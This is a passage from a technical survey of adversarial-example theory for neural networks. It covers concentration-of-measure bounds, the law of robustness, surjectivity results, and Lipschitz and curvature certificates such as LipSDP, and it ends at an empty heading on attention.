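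They compared the two kinds of label on real images by training ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, from scratch. The tasks were to separate even from odd digits in MNIST, and the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five. On both, the networks trained with ten labels kept higher accuracy under a gradient attack than those trained with two as the perturbation radius grew. Because only one attack was used, these accuracies are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The method also requires someone to know the clusters and label them.

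### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal keep the two class labels and change the neurons. The output of a neuron with weight vector w becomes

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output times the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. Examples at a wide angle to w therefore have little influence on the neuron, so the neuron turns towards one nearby cluster instead of the class average. If p is too large, training stalls because almost all outputs become tiny.

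The power p also matters after training. Suppose there are 100 clusters, half of them positive, and the network has one neuron per centre. A change of length 0.5 from a positive centre, spread evenly over all the centres, alters each inner product μ_k·x by 0.05. With p = 3 the score becomes 0.95³ − 50 × 0.05³, or about 0.85. With p = 1 the same weight vectors give 0.95 − 50 × 0.05 = −1.55. So a network that has learned every centre can still be fragile if many small contributions add up. Here the power suppresses those contributions. The robust network of Vardi and colleagues suppresses them with negative biases, and that of Li and colleagues with the softmax.

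In 2024, Min and Vidal proved only part of what happens in training. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) completed the proof for every p above 2. Without training on adversarial examples, gradient flow finds a network that withstands changes of length close to √2/2 (about 0.71), the limit for any classifier on these data. The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, equal numbers of examples from each cluster, little scatter within clusters, and small starting weights balanced between the two layers.

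Their experiments on artificial data agree with the theory. With ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 neurons, the ReLU network learned only the two class averages, while the network with p = 3 learned all ten centres. With twenty clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a linear classifier, two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, and a network with the smooth tanh activation all fell well short of the best robustness, while the network with p = 3 came close to it.

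A larger p also made networks more robust at telling even digits from odd ones in MNIST, and slightly improved their ordinary accuracy. But the neurons didn't learn the individual digits, so the theorem doesn't explain the gain. Min and Vidal suggest that the hidden layer keeps more distinct features when p is larger, but they have not proved this.

### Which assumptions make the difference

The positive and negative theorems assume nearly the same clusters but different activation functions or labels, so the clusters don't explain why the theorems disagree. Min and Vidal need small starting weights to reach a robust network, but Li and colleagues also need them for their negative result, which proves that a ReLU network averages its features. The negative result of Vardi and colleagues holds for any starting weights that lead to a perfect fit. An engineer training a ReLU network on coarse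 labels therefore can't rely on small starting weights alone to make it robust.

The gap also depends on the number of clusters, K. The best margin is √(K/2) times the averaging network's, or about 7 times for 100 clusters. With two clusters, one per class, the margins are equal because each class's average is its cluster centre.

The implicit bias may help under other conditions on the data. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) cites a result by Englert and Lazić for "orthogonally separable" data, in which inputs of the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs of different classes do not. With such data, the bias towards a large score margin may prevent adversarial reprogramming, an attack that makes a network perform a different task.

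### The best margin can take very long to reach

Even when the limit of training is robust, gradient descent may approach it slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* proves this for a network with four trainable numbers,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂),

with a negative training example at −1, a positive one at 1, and the exponential loss. If both examples are classified correctly at some point, gradient flow converges in direction to (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (½, ½, −½, ½). The score is then x between the two examples, so the boundary is at 0 and the margin is 1, the best possible. This doesn't contradict Vardi and colleagues, because in one dimension with these inputs their theorem would allow at most a third of a training example.

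Ordinary gradient descent has the same limit, but for almost all starting weights the gap to the best margin shrinks only like 1/ln(t), as mentioned earlier. Late in training, the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the starting weights. The denominator grows only like ln(t), because the updates from the exponential loss shrink as the scores rise.

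How much this matters depends on the margin required. With starting weights of 2.5 and −0.5, zero biases and a step size of 0.05, the numerator tends to 1. After a million steps the boundary is about 0.08 from the centre, so the margin is already 0.92. A margin of 0.99 would take about 10^44 steps.

The paper's simulation used this step size and 10,000 random starts, of which 2,368 went on to classify both examples correctly. By the paper's calculation, the numerator ends above 1 in about 10% of such runs. In this small model, the slow rate mostly keeps training from reaching the last few per cent of the margin. The paper argues, without proving it, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since part of a larger network can have the same dynamics. Methods that enlarge the step as the loss falls are much faster for linear classifiers, but in a ReLU network too large a step can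 switch a neuron off permanently.

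## What the data alone imply for every classifier

Proofs that assume random weights or gradient descent apply only to particular kinds of network. In 2018 several groups instead asked what the distribution of the data alone implies about adversarial examples. Their theorems cover every classifier, but only under assumptions about the data.

### Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator

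The squared coordinates of a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n, or 0.032 for n = 1,000. In that case, the first coordinate, which we can call the height above the equator, is nearly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.032, so only about 0.08% of the surface lies below a height of −0.1. The northern half and all the points within 0.1 of it therefore make up 99.9% of the surface. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, adding the points within 0.1 of the northern half would increase its share of the surface from 50% to only 55%.

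Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. It doesn't depend on the shape of the set, because an isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all sets covering half the surface, the half-sphere grows least when one adds every point within a given distance. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use an explicit version. A set covering at least half the sphere, together with all points within distance ε of it along the surface, covers at least this share:

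1 − √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 this is 99.6%, slightly less than the true figure for the half-sphere.

The argument also extends to a good classifier, whose errors cover much less than half the sphere. Suppose they cover 1%. They are farthest from everything else, on average, when they form a cap around one pole. In 1,000 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface extends to within 0.074 of the equator. Adding all the points within 0.074 of the cap extends it to the equator, and adding those within a further 0.1 covers all but 0.08% of the sphere. So 99.9% of inputs lie within about 0.174 of an error, although the classifier labels 99% of inputs correctly. For comparison, two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart.

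### What an error rate implies

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, turned this argument into a formula. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. An error rate of 1% gives 2.33/√1,000, or 0.074. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

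They tested the formula on an artificial task in 500 dimensions, where the classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. They trained 60 networks of three designs. When the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance at which an attack found an error on the inner sphere was close to the maximum that the formula allows. Changing the design therefore increased this distance by almost nothing at a given error rate. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but the attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18.

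A classifier that checks whether the length of the input exceeds 1.15 makes no errors on this task and withstands any change smaller than 0.15. The theorem applies only to classifiers with a non-zero error rate, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) is mistaken when it summarises the theorem as covering even an optimal classifier.

### Classifiers that may make no errors

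Shafahi and colleagues don't assume that the classifier makes errors. They count every nearby input that gets a different answer as an adversarial example, whether or not that answer is right. If the true classes are the two halves of the sphere, a perfect classifier changes its answer within 0.1 of nearly every input, but only because those inputs really are that close to the other class. These changes aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, so the theorem limits the robustness margin but doesn't prove that the classifier makes a mistake.

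Their version for images assumes pixel values between 0 and 1 and a classifier that assigns at most half of all possible images to the class in question. For a random image from that class, the classifier is wrong or changes its answer within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the ratio of the class's highest density to the density of an even spread over all possible images. With U = 1, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.97% of images, however many pixels they have. The bound is much weaker in the maximum norm, because no change measured in that norm can exceed 1.

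*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a function g turns a vector of d independent standard normal numbers into an image. If g has Lipschitz constant L and no class makes up more than half the data, then at least 83% of images have a differently classified image within distance 2L. If L = 1, d = 10,000 and each image has about the same norm as the vector that produced it, this is a change of norm 2 to an image of norm about 100. g can also produce the altered image, so that image may really belong to the other class.

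None of these results applies to an individual nominal input, because the proofs measure how much of the data lies near an error or a boundary. In the example with a cap of errors around the north pole, the south pole is about 1.6 along the surface from the nearest error. A different classifier could have its errors around the south pole instead, and the average distance to an error would be the same. The proofs are also non-constructive.

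### How far photographs are from the assumptions

The factor U can make the bound useless for images. For example, if images have 3,072 pixel values and a class's images are spread evenly over the darker half of each value's range, then U is 2^3072. The bound then gives no information until ε reaches about 18.4, while two random images from that class are only about 11.3 apart. Photographs are far more concentrated than this because neighbouring pixels have similar values.

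Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the spread of the data matters more for robustness than the number of pixels. Replacing each pixel of every MNIST digit with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by b². They prove that it also multiplies both the best achievable robustness in Euclidean distance and the length of the images by b, so the task gets no harder relative to image length. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixel values.

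Measured robustness also falls far short of the theoretical limits. Fawzi and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 and calculated that a quarter of its images must have a differently classified neighbour within 10% of the image's length. An attack needed to change images by only 0.02% of their length to fool an ordinary network, and by 0.2% to fool an adversarially trained one. Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a set that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images as a whole, while a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. An error rate of 1% on MNIST therefore can't by itself explain why errors are so close.

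*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection. Most points of a high-dimensional region are near its boundary, but natural images may all be near the middle of their class's region. Fawzi and colleagues also reason that if human vision is robust, so that only large changes fool people, then no smooth, high-dimensional generator can describe natural images. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) suggests that L may have to be very large for real images, which would make the bound too weak to matter. Zhao likewise thinks that concentration alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

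### Separated classes have a robust classifier

Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input of the positive class, let D₋(x) be the distance to the nearest input of the negative class, and take the score

f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2.

Moving x by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At a positive input, D₊ is zero and D₋ is at least 2r, so f is at least r; at a negative input, f is at most −r. The Lipschitz certificate therefore gives every input a certified radius of r. A large enough ReLU network can approximate f arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, and if its score is always within 0.1r of f, it classifies each input correctly under every change smaller than 0.9r. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) cites Yang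 and colleagues' 2020 work, among others, for the connection between robustness and a score that varies slowly near the data.

This doesn't contradict the concentration theorems, because separated classes can't fill a high-dimensional sphere. If two sets on the 1,000-dimensional sphere are 0.2 apart, they can't both cover more than about 0.08% of it. The main question is whether natural images are spread out or leave wide gaps between classes. A finite sample can't answer it, because the sample may not include the closest pair of images from different classes.

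Even when the gap exists, a classifier has to learn where it is. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is robust if the examples cover the data densely enough. Dense coverage is realistic only when the data vary in few dimensions. In the 500-dimensional task with two spheres, a point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from an outer training example but only 1.64 from an inner one. With any feasible number of examples, the nearest-neighbour classifier would label almost every outer point as inner, although the robust classifier only needs to measure a point's distance from the centre.

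### A robust network that training does not find

Gilmer and colleagues also started a network from weights that separated the two spheres perfectly. After 1,000 training steps, an attack could find errors, although the average loss on test points was still falling. Training minimizes average loss, which can fall even as the worst case gets worse.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that for some tasks no training method can succeed if the size of the network is fixed in advance. They construct classification tasks and data distributions for which, given enough data, three things hold with high probability:

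- some network of the fixed size classifies all the training and test data correctly;
- every network of that size gives a wrong answer very close to at least q of the data points, after a change to no more than two coordinates;
- a network of another size, which depends on the data, is right at every data point and in a small neighbourhood of each.

Adversarial training can't help with these tasks, because the second statement covers every network of the chosen size. The accurate networks rely on a feature that matches the labels, but a tiny change to the input can reverse that feature.

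The constructed tasks are far from those used in practice. For a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, even q = 1 requires around 10^15 data points, ignoring an unspecified constant. The neighbourhood in the third statement also shrinks with the fourth power of the amount of data, so doubling the data makes it 16 times smaller. The theorem establishes that a robust network can exist while every network in the search is fragile, but it is not evidence that this happens with photographs. A second theorem of theirs shows that some networks provably come close to the minimum of a standard training problem, yet no algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute them with a probability above 1/2.

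Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn distinguish the amount of data needed to learn a robust classifier from the amount of computation. If a finite list of candidates contains a robust classifier, one can find a good one by testing each candidate on the training examples and all their allowed changes. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so for 2^d candidates a constant multiple of d examples is enough. But testing every candidate takes time exponential in d.

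They then build a task for which they can prove that a large class of algorithms does no better. In a few hidden directions, the two classes mostly take values in separate, interleaved ranges. In all other directions, both follow the same normal distribution. A classifier that uses the hidden directions withstands large changes to the input, because the differences between the classes add up across those directions. Finding the directions is hard, because the averages of x, x², x³ and so on, where x is the value along a hidden direction, match those of a normal distribution up to a high power. One extra coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can easily learn to classify without errors from this coordinate, but a change of size ρ makes it misclassify.

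The proof covers algorithms that learn only through statistical queries, each of which returns a slightly inexact average of some function over the data. Gradient descent qualifies, since a gradient is an average over examples. For any budget above ρ, such an algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d to learn a robust classifier. The proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour methods, though Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn expect them to fail too. They leave open whether robust classifiers are this hard to learn on any natural data, which one would need to know before attributing the fragility of image classifiers to computational limits.

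### The law of robustness

The size of a network sets another limit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider fitting n noisy labels in d dimensions with a model that has p parameters. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of any good fit must be at least about

√(nd / p).

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is 153.6 million:

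| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1 million | 12.4 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 153.6 million | 1 |

By the usual rule of thumb, 50,000 parameters are enough to fit 50,000 labels. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about 3,072 times as many parameters.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at most points, so it fits both labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least nd/p.

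The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The inputs have a typical length of about 1, and every function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them (this property is called isoperimetry). A mixture of several such distributions also qualifies.
- The labels contain noise that no function of the input could predict, and the model fits the training labels more closely than this noise allows without memorising some of it.
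- The weights are no larger than some polynomial in n and d. With unlimited weights the law fails for networks with three layers.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, which are not small. For a mixture of ten distributions, one for each CIFAR-10 class, the formal theorem would need more than 668,000 images to guarantee its conclusion with 90% probability. The dimension is also uncertain. If the images effectively varied in only 40 dimensions, which is one estimate for the larger ImageNet collection, the figure for a million parameters would fall from 12.4 to 1.4. Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with published experiments on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at around 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. The law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters for an effective dimension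 of 15 to 150.

The argument relies mainly on the assumption of isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that this assumption makes the chance of fitting random labels fall faster than a general bound for functions with limited output would imply. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the assumption and requires only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that the resulting lower bound is of order n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so rules out almost nothing.

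The law also limits certificates more directly than it limits robustness. For images of length 1, a network that outputs exactly 1 or −1 on the training images and has a Lipschitz constant of 12.4 gets a certified radius of 0.08. But the steepest slope may lie far from any image, so the true margins can be larger. The law does not apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise. With enough parameters, a smooth fit exists. When the training inputs are at least 1 apart, one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each of them. This takes n(d + 1) parameters and gives a bounded Lipschitz constant whatever the labels are.

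### Any output from some input

An input that produces a given output can exist without being close to anything of interest. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that several common components can produce every possible output. One of them is the block

g(x) = x + h(x),

in which the network first normalises x to a limited length and then applies a continuous function, so h(x) never exceeds some length M. In one dimension the reason is easy to see. The term h(x) can shift the result by at most M, so g runs from very negative to very positive values as x does, and a continuous function passes through everything in between. In higher dimensions, producing the output y means finding an x with x = y − h(x). The right-hand side maps a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves some point of the ball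 where it is.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are chains of such blocks, so for almost all settings of the weights they too can produce every output. Networks made only of ReLU layers don't generally have this property. For example, the small network's score stays within the range from −1/2 to 1/2.

The theorem guarantees that the required input lies in a large ball around zero, but not that it lies near a given x. The same equation implies that some input producing y lies within 2M + ‖y − g(x)‖ of x. But this bound is never below 2M, even when y is almost identical to g(x), so it can't prove that an adversarial example exists within a small budget.

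In the proof, an attacker on a language model can choose the lists of numbers that represent the words. Jiang and Haghtalab used this freedom to make GPT-2, released in 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. The theorem also doesn't cover someone typing a prompt, who can supply only the lists that correspond to actual words.

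## Deriving conditions on the weights that rule adversarial examples out

Training a network until the existence theorems no longer apply to it does not prove that it is robust. The conditions in those theorems are sufficient for an adversarial example but not necessary, so one may still exist when they fail. Proving that none exists within a given perturbation budget requires a separate condition that is sufficient for absence.

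At x = 2, for example, the zero gradient of the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2 breaks the conditions of the one-step proofs, although there is a boundary 1.5 away. The boundary can also be much closer. Take the steeper network

f(x) = ReLU(100x) − ReLU(100x − 1) − 1/2.

At x = 0.011 the score is again 1/2 and the gradient is again zero, but the boundary is at 0.005, only 0.006 away. A training penalty on the gradient at this input would be zero.

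No published method appears to turn an existence theorem directly into a training constraint. The theorems on random weights that Daniely and Mehalel review concern which networks have adversarial examples and how to find them. The closest work is *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024), which changes a trained network's weights as little as possible, subject to the constraint that no change to an input within the budget causes an error on any training input the network originally classified correctly. This is the right constraint, but it covers infinitely many altered inputs, and the paper checks it only with an attack. A proof requires conditions that a computer can check from the weights.

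### The product of the spectral norms

Suppose two inputs to a layer differ by v. Their weighted sums then differ by Wv, because the bias cancels. The length of Wv is at most ‖W‖ times the length of v, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it can't increase the difference. Applying this to each of K layers in turn gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Together with the Lipschitz certificate, this is a condition on the weights. A correctly classified input has no adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of ε if its score margin exceeds

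- ε times the product, for a network with a single score;
- √2 · ε times the product, for a network with several classes.

The spectral norms are quick to compute, even for large networks, but the required score margin can grow very fast with depth. With a budget of 0.1 and a spectral norm of 2 in every layer, a classifier with several classes needs a score margin of 1.1 if it has three layers and 145 if it has ten.

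Other components have their own factors, which Luo and colleagues list. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13, so 24 GELU layers multiply the bound by nearly 19. A residual block, which adds its input x to a function φ(x), has a constant of at most 1 plus φ's constant, because a change in x reaches the output both directly and through φ. If each φ has a constant of 0.5, ten such blocks have a bound of about 58.

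In the small network, the first weight matrix is the column (1, 1) and the second is the row (1, −1). Both have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2 and the certified radius at x = 2 is 0.25, a sixth of the true margin. The product is too large because the first layer's worst-case output is not the second layer's worst-case input. The first matrix maps every change in x to a multiple of (1, 1), while the second stretches vectors along (1, −1) the most and maps (1, 1) to zero. The ReLUs can turn (1, 1) into (1, 0) by blocking one neuron, but they can never turn it into (1, −1).

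### A matrix inequality for one hidden layer

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gets a smaller bound on the Lipschitz constant by using the fact that ReLU never reverses a change in its input, as well as never magnifying it. ReLU's slope between any two points is between 0 and 1, and the same is true of tanh and the sigmoid.

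Take a network with one hidden layer, W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁. Let a be a change in the input, let v = W₀a be the resulting change in the weighted sums, and let u be the change in the neurons' outputs. For each neuron i, the output change u_i lies between 0 and v_i, so

u_i (v_i − u_i) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by W₁u, and the aim is to show that ‖W₁u‖² ≤ L²‖a‖². Choose a non-negative number t_i for each neuron and require that, for all a and u,

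‖W₁u‖² − L²‖a‖² + 2 Σ t_i u_i (v_i − u_i) ≤ 0.

For changes that the network can produce, the sum is never negative, so the first two terms together must be zero or less, which is what we wanted to show.

The left-hand side is a quadratic function of a and u. If T is the diagonal matrix with entries t_i, the requirement is that the symmetric block matrix with rows

(−L²I, W₀ᵀT) and (TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁)

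has no positive eigenvalue. Each block comes from one part of the inequality:

- −L²I comes from −L²‖a‖², the output change that the bound permits.
- W₁ᵀW₁ comes from ‖W₁u‖², the output change that occurs.
- TW₀ and its transpose come from the products t_i u_i v_i, since v = W₀a.
- −2T comes from the terms −2t_i u_i².

This is a linear matrix inequality in L² and T. Semidefinite programming, a standard type of convex optimisation, can therefore find the smallest L² that satisfies it. Fazlyab and colleagues call the method LipSDP.

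For the small network, setting T = I and L = 1 gives the matrix with rows (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1). Its eigenvalues are −3, 0 and 0, so the inequality recovers the exact constant, L = 1. This gives a certified radius of 0.5 at x = 2, twice the radius from the product.

For a network with one hidden layer, the matrix inequality never gives a worse bound than the product ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖. If every t_i equals ‖W₁‖², the inequality holds with L equal to that product, and optimising over T can only reduce L.

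### Why T has to be diagonal

The original paper also allowed T to have off-diagonal entries, which couple pairs of neurons. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this version is wrong, although it was supposed to be the most accurate.

The coupled version assumes that the difference between two neurons' outputs behaves like a single neuron's output, so it never changes by more than the difference between their weighted sums does, and never in the opposite direction. ReLU can violate this assumption. Suppose one neuron's weighted sum rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first sum minus the second rises by 0.5, but the first output minus the second falls by 1, because the first neuron's output stays at 0 while the second's rises from 0 to 1.

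The error is severe for the small network. Both of its neurons have weight 1, so any change in x changes both weighted sums equally. The coupled version then treats the output changes as equal too, so the score would never change. It therefore accepts any positive L, however small, and certifies any radius at x = 2, although the margin is 1.5. The coupled version fails in the same way on Pauli and colleagues' own example, a two-neuron tanh network that approximates a cosine.

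Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the coupled version's bounds almost coincided with lower bounds on the true constant. A method that can return values that are too small may also come close to a lower bound, so this agreement does not show that the bounds are accurate. The proof is valid when T is diagonal.

### More layers and other activations

For a deeper network, LipSDP uses one larger matrix that covers all the layers, with one t_i for each hidden neuron. The computation required grows quickly with width and depth. Fazlyab and colleagues also give a version with a single number per layer, which takes less computation but gives a looser bound. Later methods split the problem into smaller ones or use faster solvers, but according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they still scale much worse than the product of norms.

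Using the condition in training raises another difficulty, because the weights are then unknowns too, and the block W₁ᵀW₁ is quadratic in them. Pauli and colleagues rewrite the condition as an equivalent one on a larger matrix, with rows

(−L²I, W₀ᵀT, 0), (TW₀, −2T, W₁ᵀ) and (0, W₁, −I).

For a fixed T, this is linear in L² and in the weights, so a training method can impose it as a convex constraint. Fixing T has a price, since weights that satisfy the condition for some other T may fail it for the chosen one. (The rewriting also takes 0 as the lowest slope of the activation, which is exact for ReLU and tanh.)

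The argument applies only to activations with slopes between 0 and 1, which excludes some used in robust networks. MaxMin, for example, sorts a pair of numbers. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but rewriting it with ReLUs and applying LipSDP gives a looser bound of √2. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens et al., 2024) replaces the slope condition with the facts that sorting preserves the sum of a list and never increases the distance between two lists. The resulting matrix inequality applies to MaxMin and to activations that sort larger groups.

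### Conditions that depend on the input

Since L = 1 is exact for the small network, raising the certified radius above 0.5 takes a condition that depends on the input.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) defines an anchored Lipschitz constant, which is calculated only from pairs of inputs that include the nominal input. For the small network at x = 2, the largest average slope is towards x = 0, where the score has fallen by 1 over a distance of 2, so the anchored constant is 0.5 and the certified radius doubles to 1.

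A bound on the curvature also gives a local condition. For a score s whose gradient has length g and changes by at most B per unit of distance, the two-sided bound for smooth scores gives a certified radius of

(√(g² + 2Bs) − g) / B.

Making this a condition on the weights requires a bound on B. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derives one for networks with smooth activations. With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives is W₀ᵀDW₀, where D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the output weights multiplied by the activation's second derivatives. Only the activation's second derivatives depend on the input, so replacing them with their highest and lowest possible values gives a bound for all inputs.

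The small network can be made smooth by replacing each ReLU(z) with ln(1 + e^(4z))/4, whose second derivative lies between 0 and 1. The boundary stays at exactly 1/2, so the margin at x = 2 is still 1.5. The second derivative of the score is the difference of two numbers between 0 and 1, so B = 1. At x = 2 the score is 0.496 and the slope is 0.018, which gives a certified radius of 0.98. Using the smooth network's exact Lipschitz constant, 0.76, would give a certified radius of only 0.65.

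The corresponding existence test requires g² to exceed 2Bs. Here g² is about 0.0003 and 2Bs is about 0.99, so the test fails at every budget, even though adversarial examples exist at distances just above 1.5. Entesari and colleagues call this test an attack certificate and note that it can fail in this way. The same curvature bound therefore gives one condition for existence and another for absence, and neither is the negation of the other.

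### What it costs to bound the curvature

The network has to be smooth, which excludes ReLU, and being barely smooth isn't enough. If 40 replaces both 4s in the activation above, it follows ReLU much more closely, but B rises to 10 and the certified radius falls to 0.32, below the 0.5 that the Lipschitz certificate gives. Entesari and colleagues prove that the curvature certificate is at least as good as a Lipschitz certificate with radius r if

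B ≤ 2(s − gr) / r².

With s = 0.5, g = 0 and r = 0.5, the limit on B is 4.

Depth makes the bound looser. When a function f follows a function g, Entesari and colleagues bound the curvature of the combination, in Euclidean distance, by

(curvature of g) · L_f + (curvature of f) · L_g².

The bound on the network's curvature depends on the square of the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers. If ten layers each have a curvature of at most 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the bound is 10. If the Lipschitz constants are at most 2 instead, the bound is 523,776. Keeping this bound low therefore also requires keeping the spectral norms low.

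Singla and Feizi measured the effect by adding a small penalty on the curvature bound to the training of sigmoid networks on MNIST:

| Layers | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Mean radius without penalty | Mean radius with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.37% | 98.08% | 0.485 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 98.37% | 97.71% | 0.069 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 98.39% | 97.41% | 0.005 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the certificate is nearly useless at four layers. The penalty lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. But these radii come from only 150 correctly classified images, and they cover only a switch to the class with the second-highest score, which doesn't always have the closest boundary.

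Larger penalties reduce accuracy further but make more certificates exact. Singla and Feizi compute the radius by solving a convex problem, and if the solution lies on the boundary with the runner-up class, it is provably the closest point on that boundary to the input. For a four-layer network, this happened for 0.01% of test images without a penalty and for 19.53% with a larger one, while accuracy fell from 98.22% to 95.24%.

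### Batch normalisation

The product rule needs a finite constant for every layer, including the batch normalisation layers in many image classifiers, which rescale each feature according to its size across a batch of inputs. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves all lengths.

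In their model, a matrix X has one row for each input in the batch and one column for each feature. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix and then rescales every column to length 1. The multiplication preserves the size of any change to X, but it can leave a column shorter than 1, and dividing that column by its length magnifies changes in it.

A batch of two inputs with two features is enough to show this. If every layer rotates the features by 30 degrees, identical columns stay identical, but when the columns point in slightly different directions, each layer exactly doubles the tangent of the angle between them. An angle with a tangent of one millionth becomes 46 degrees after 20 layers. A change of about one millionth in the input therefore changes the output by more than 0.5, an amplification of over 500,000, even though the product of the spectral norms of the weights is 1.

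Soleymani and colleagues explain the effect by rank, the number of independent columns. Two identical columns have rank 1, and multiplying by a matrix or rescaling columns cannot raise the rank. The slightly altered batch has rank 2, and the layers gradually turn its columns to point in clearly different directions, so the two batches start almost equal and end a fixed distance apart. The theorem is for networks without activation functions, and the paper extends it to ReLU and to batch normalisation that also subtracts the mean.

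The large Lipschitz constant here reflects a real vulnerability rather than an overly conservative certificate. Soleymani and colleagues show this by adding a linear output layer that separates the two final results. The resulting classifier has a score margin that doesn't shrink with depth, but a change that is exponentially small in the depth flips its answer.

Their experiments confirm the growth for pairs of inputs built in this way. For random pairs of nearby inputs, the amplification hardly changed with depth, even at the 95th percentile. The theorem therefore describes the worst case, with weights chosen to produce it. It also assumes the network computes the scaling from the current batch. After training, most networks compute it from fixed averages saved during training instead, which turns the normalisation into an ordinary linear layer. The product rule then applies again, though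 the layer's factor can be large.

Soleymani and colleagues also tested whether noise harms accuracy more when it raises an image's rank. They added noise of equal strength to CIFAR-10 images and tested a ResNet-56 with batch normalisation on them. Noise that changed only an image's singular values, without adding new directions, reduced accuracy much less than independent noise on pixels, rows or columns. Smaller networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gave similar results. These experiments are only loosely connected to the theorem, which concerns the rank of a batch rather than the rank of a single image's pixel grid. All the networks used batch normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show that normalisation caused the difference.

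### Attention

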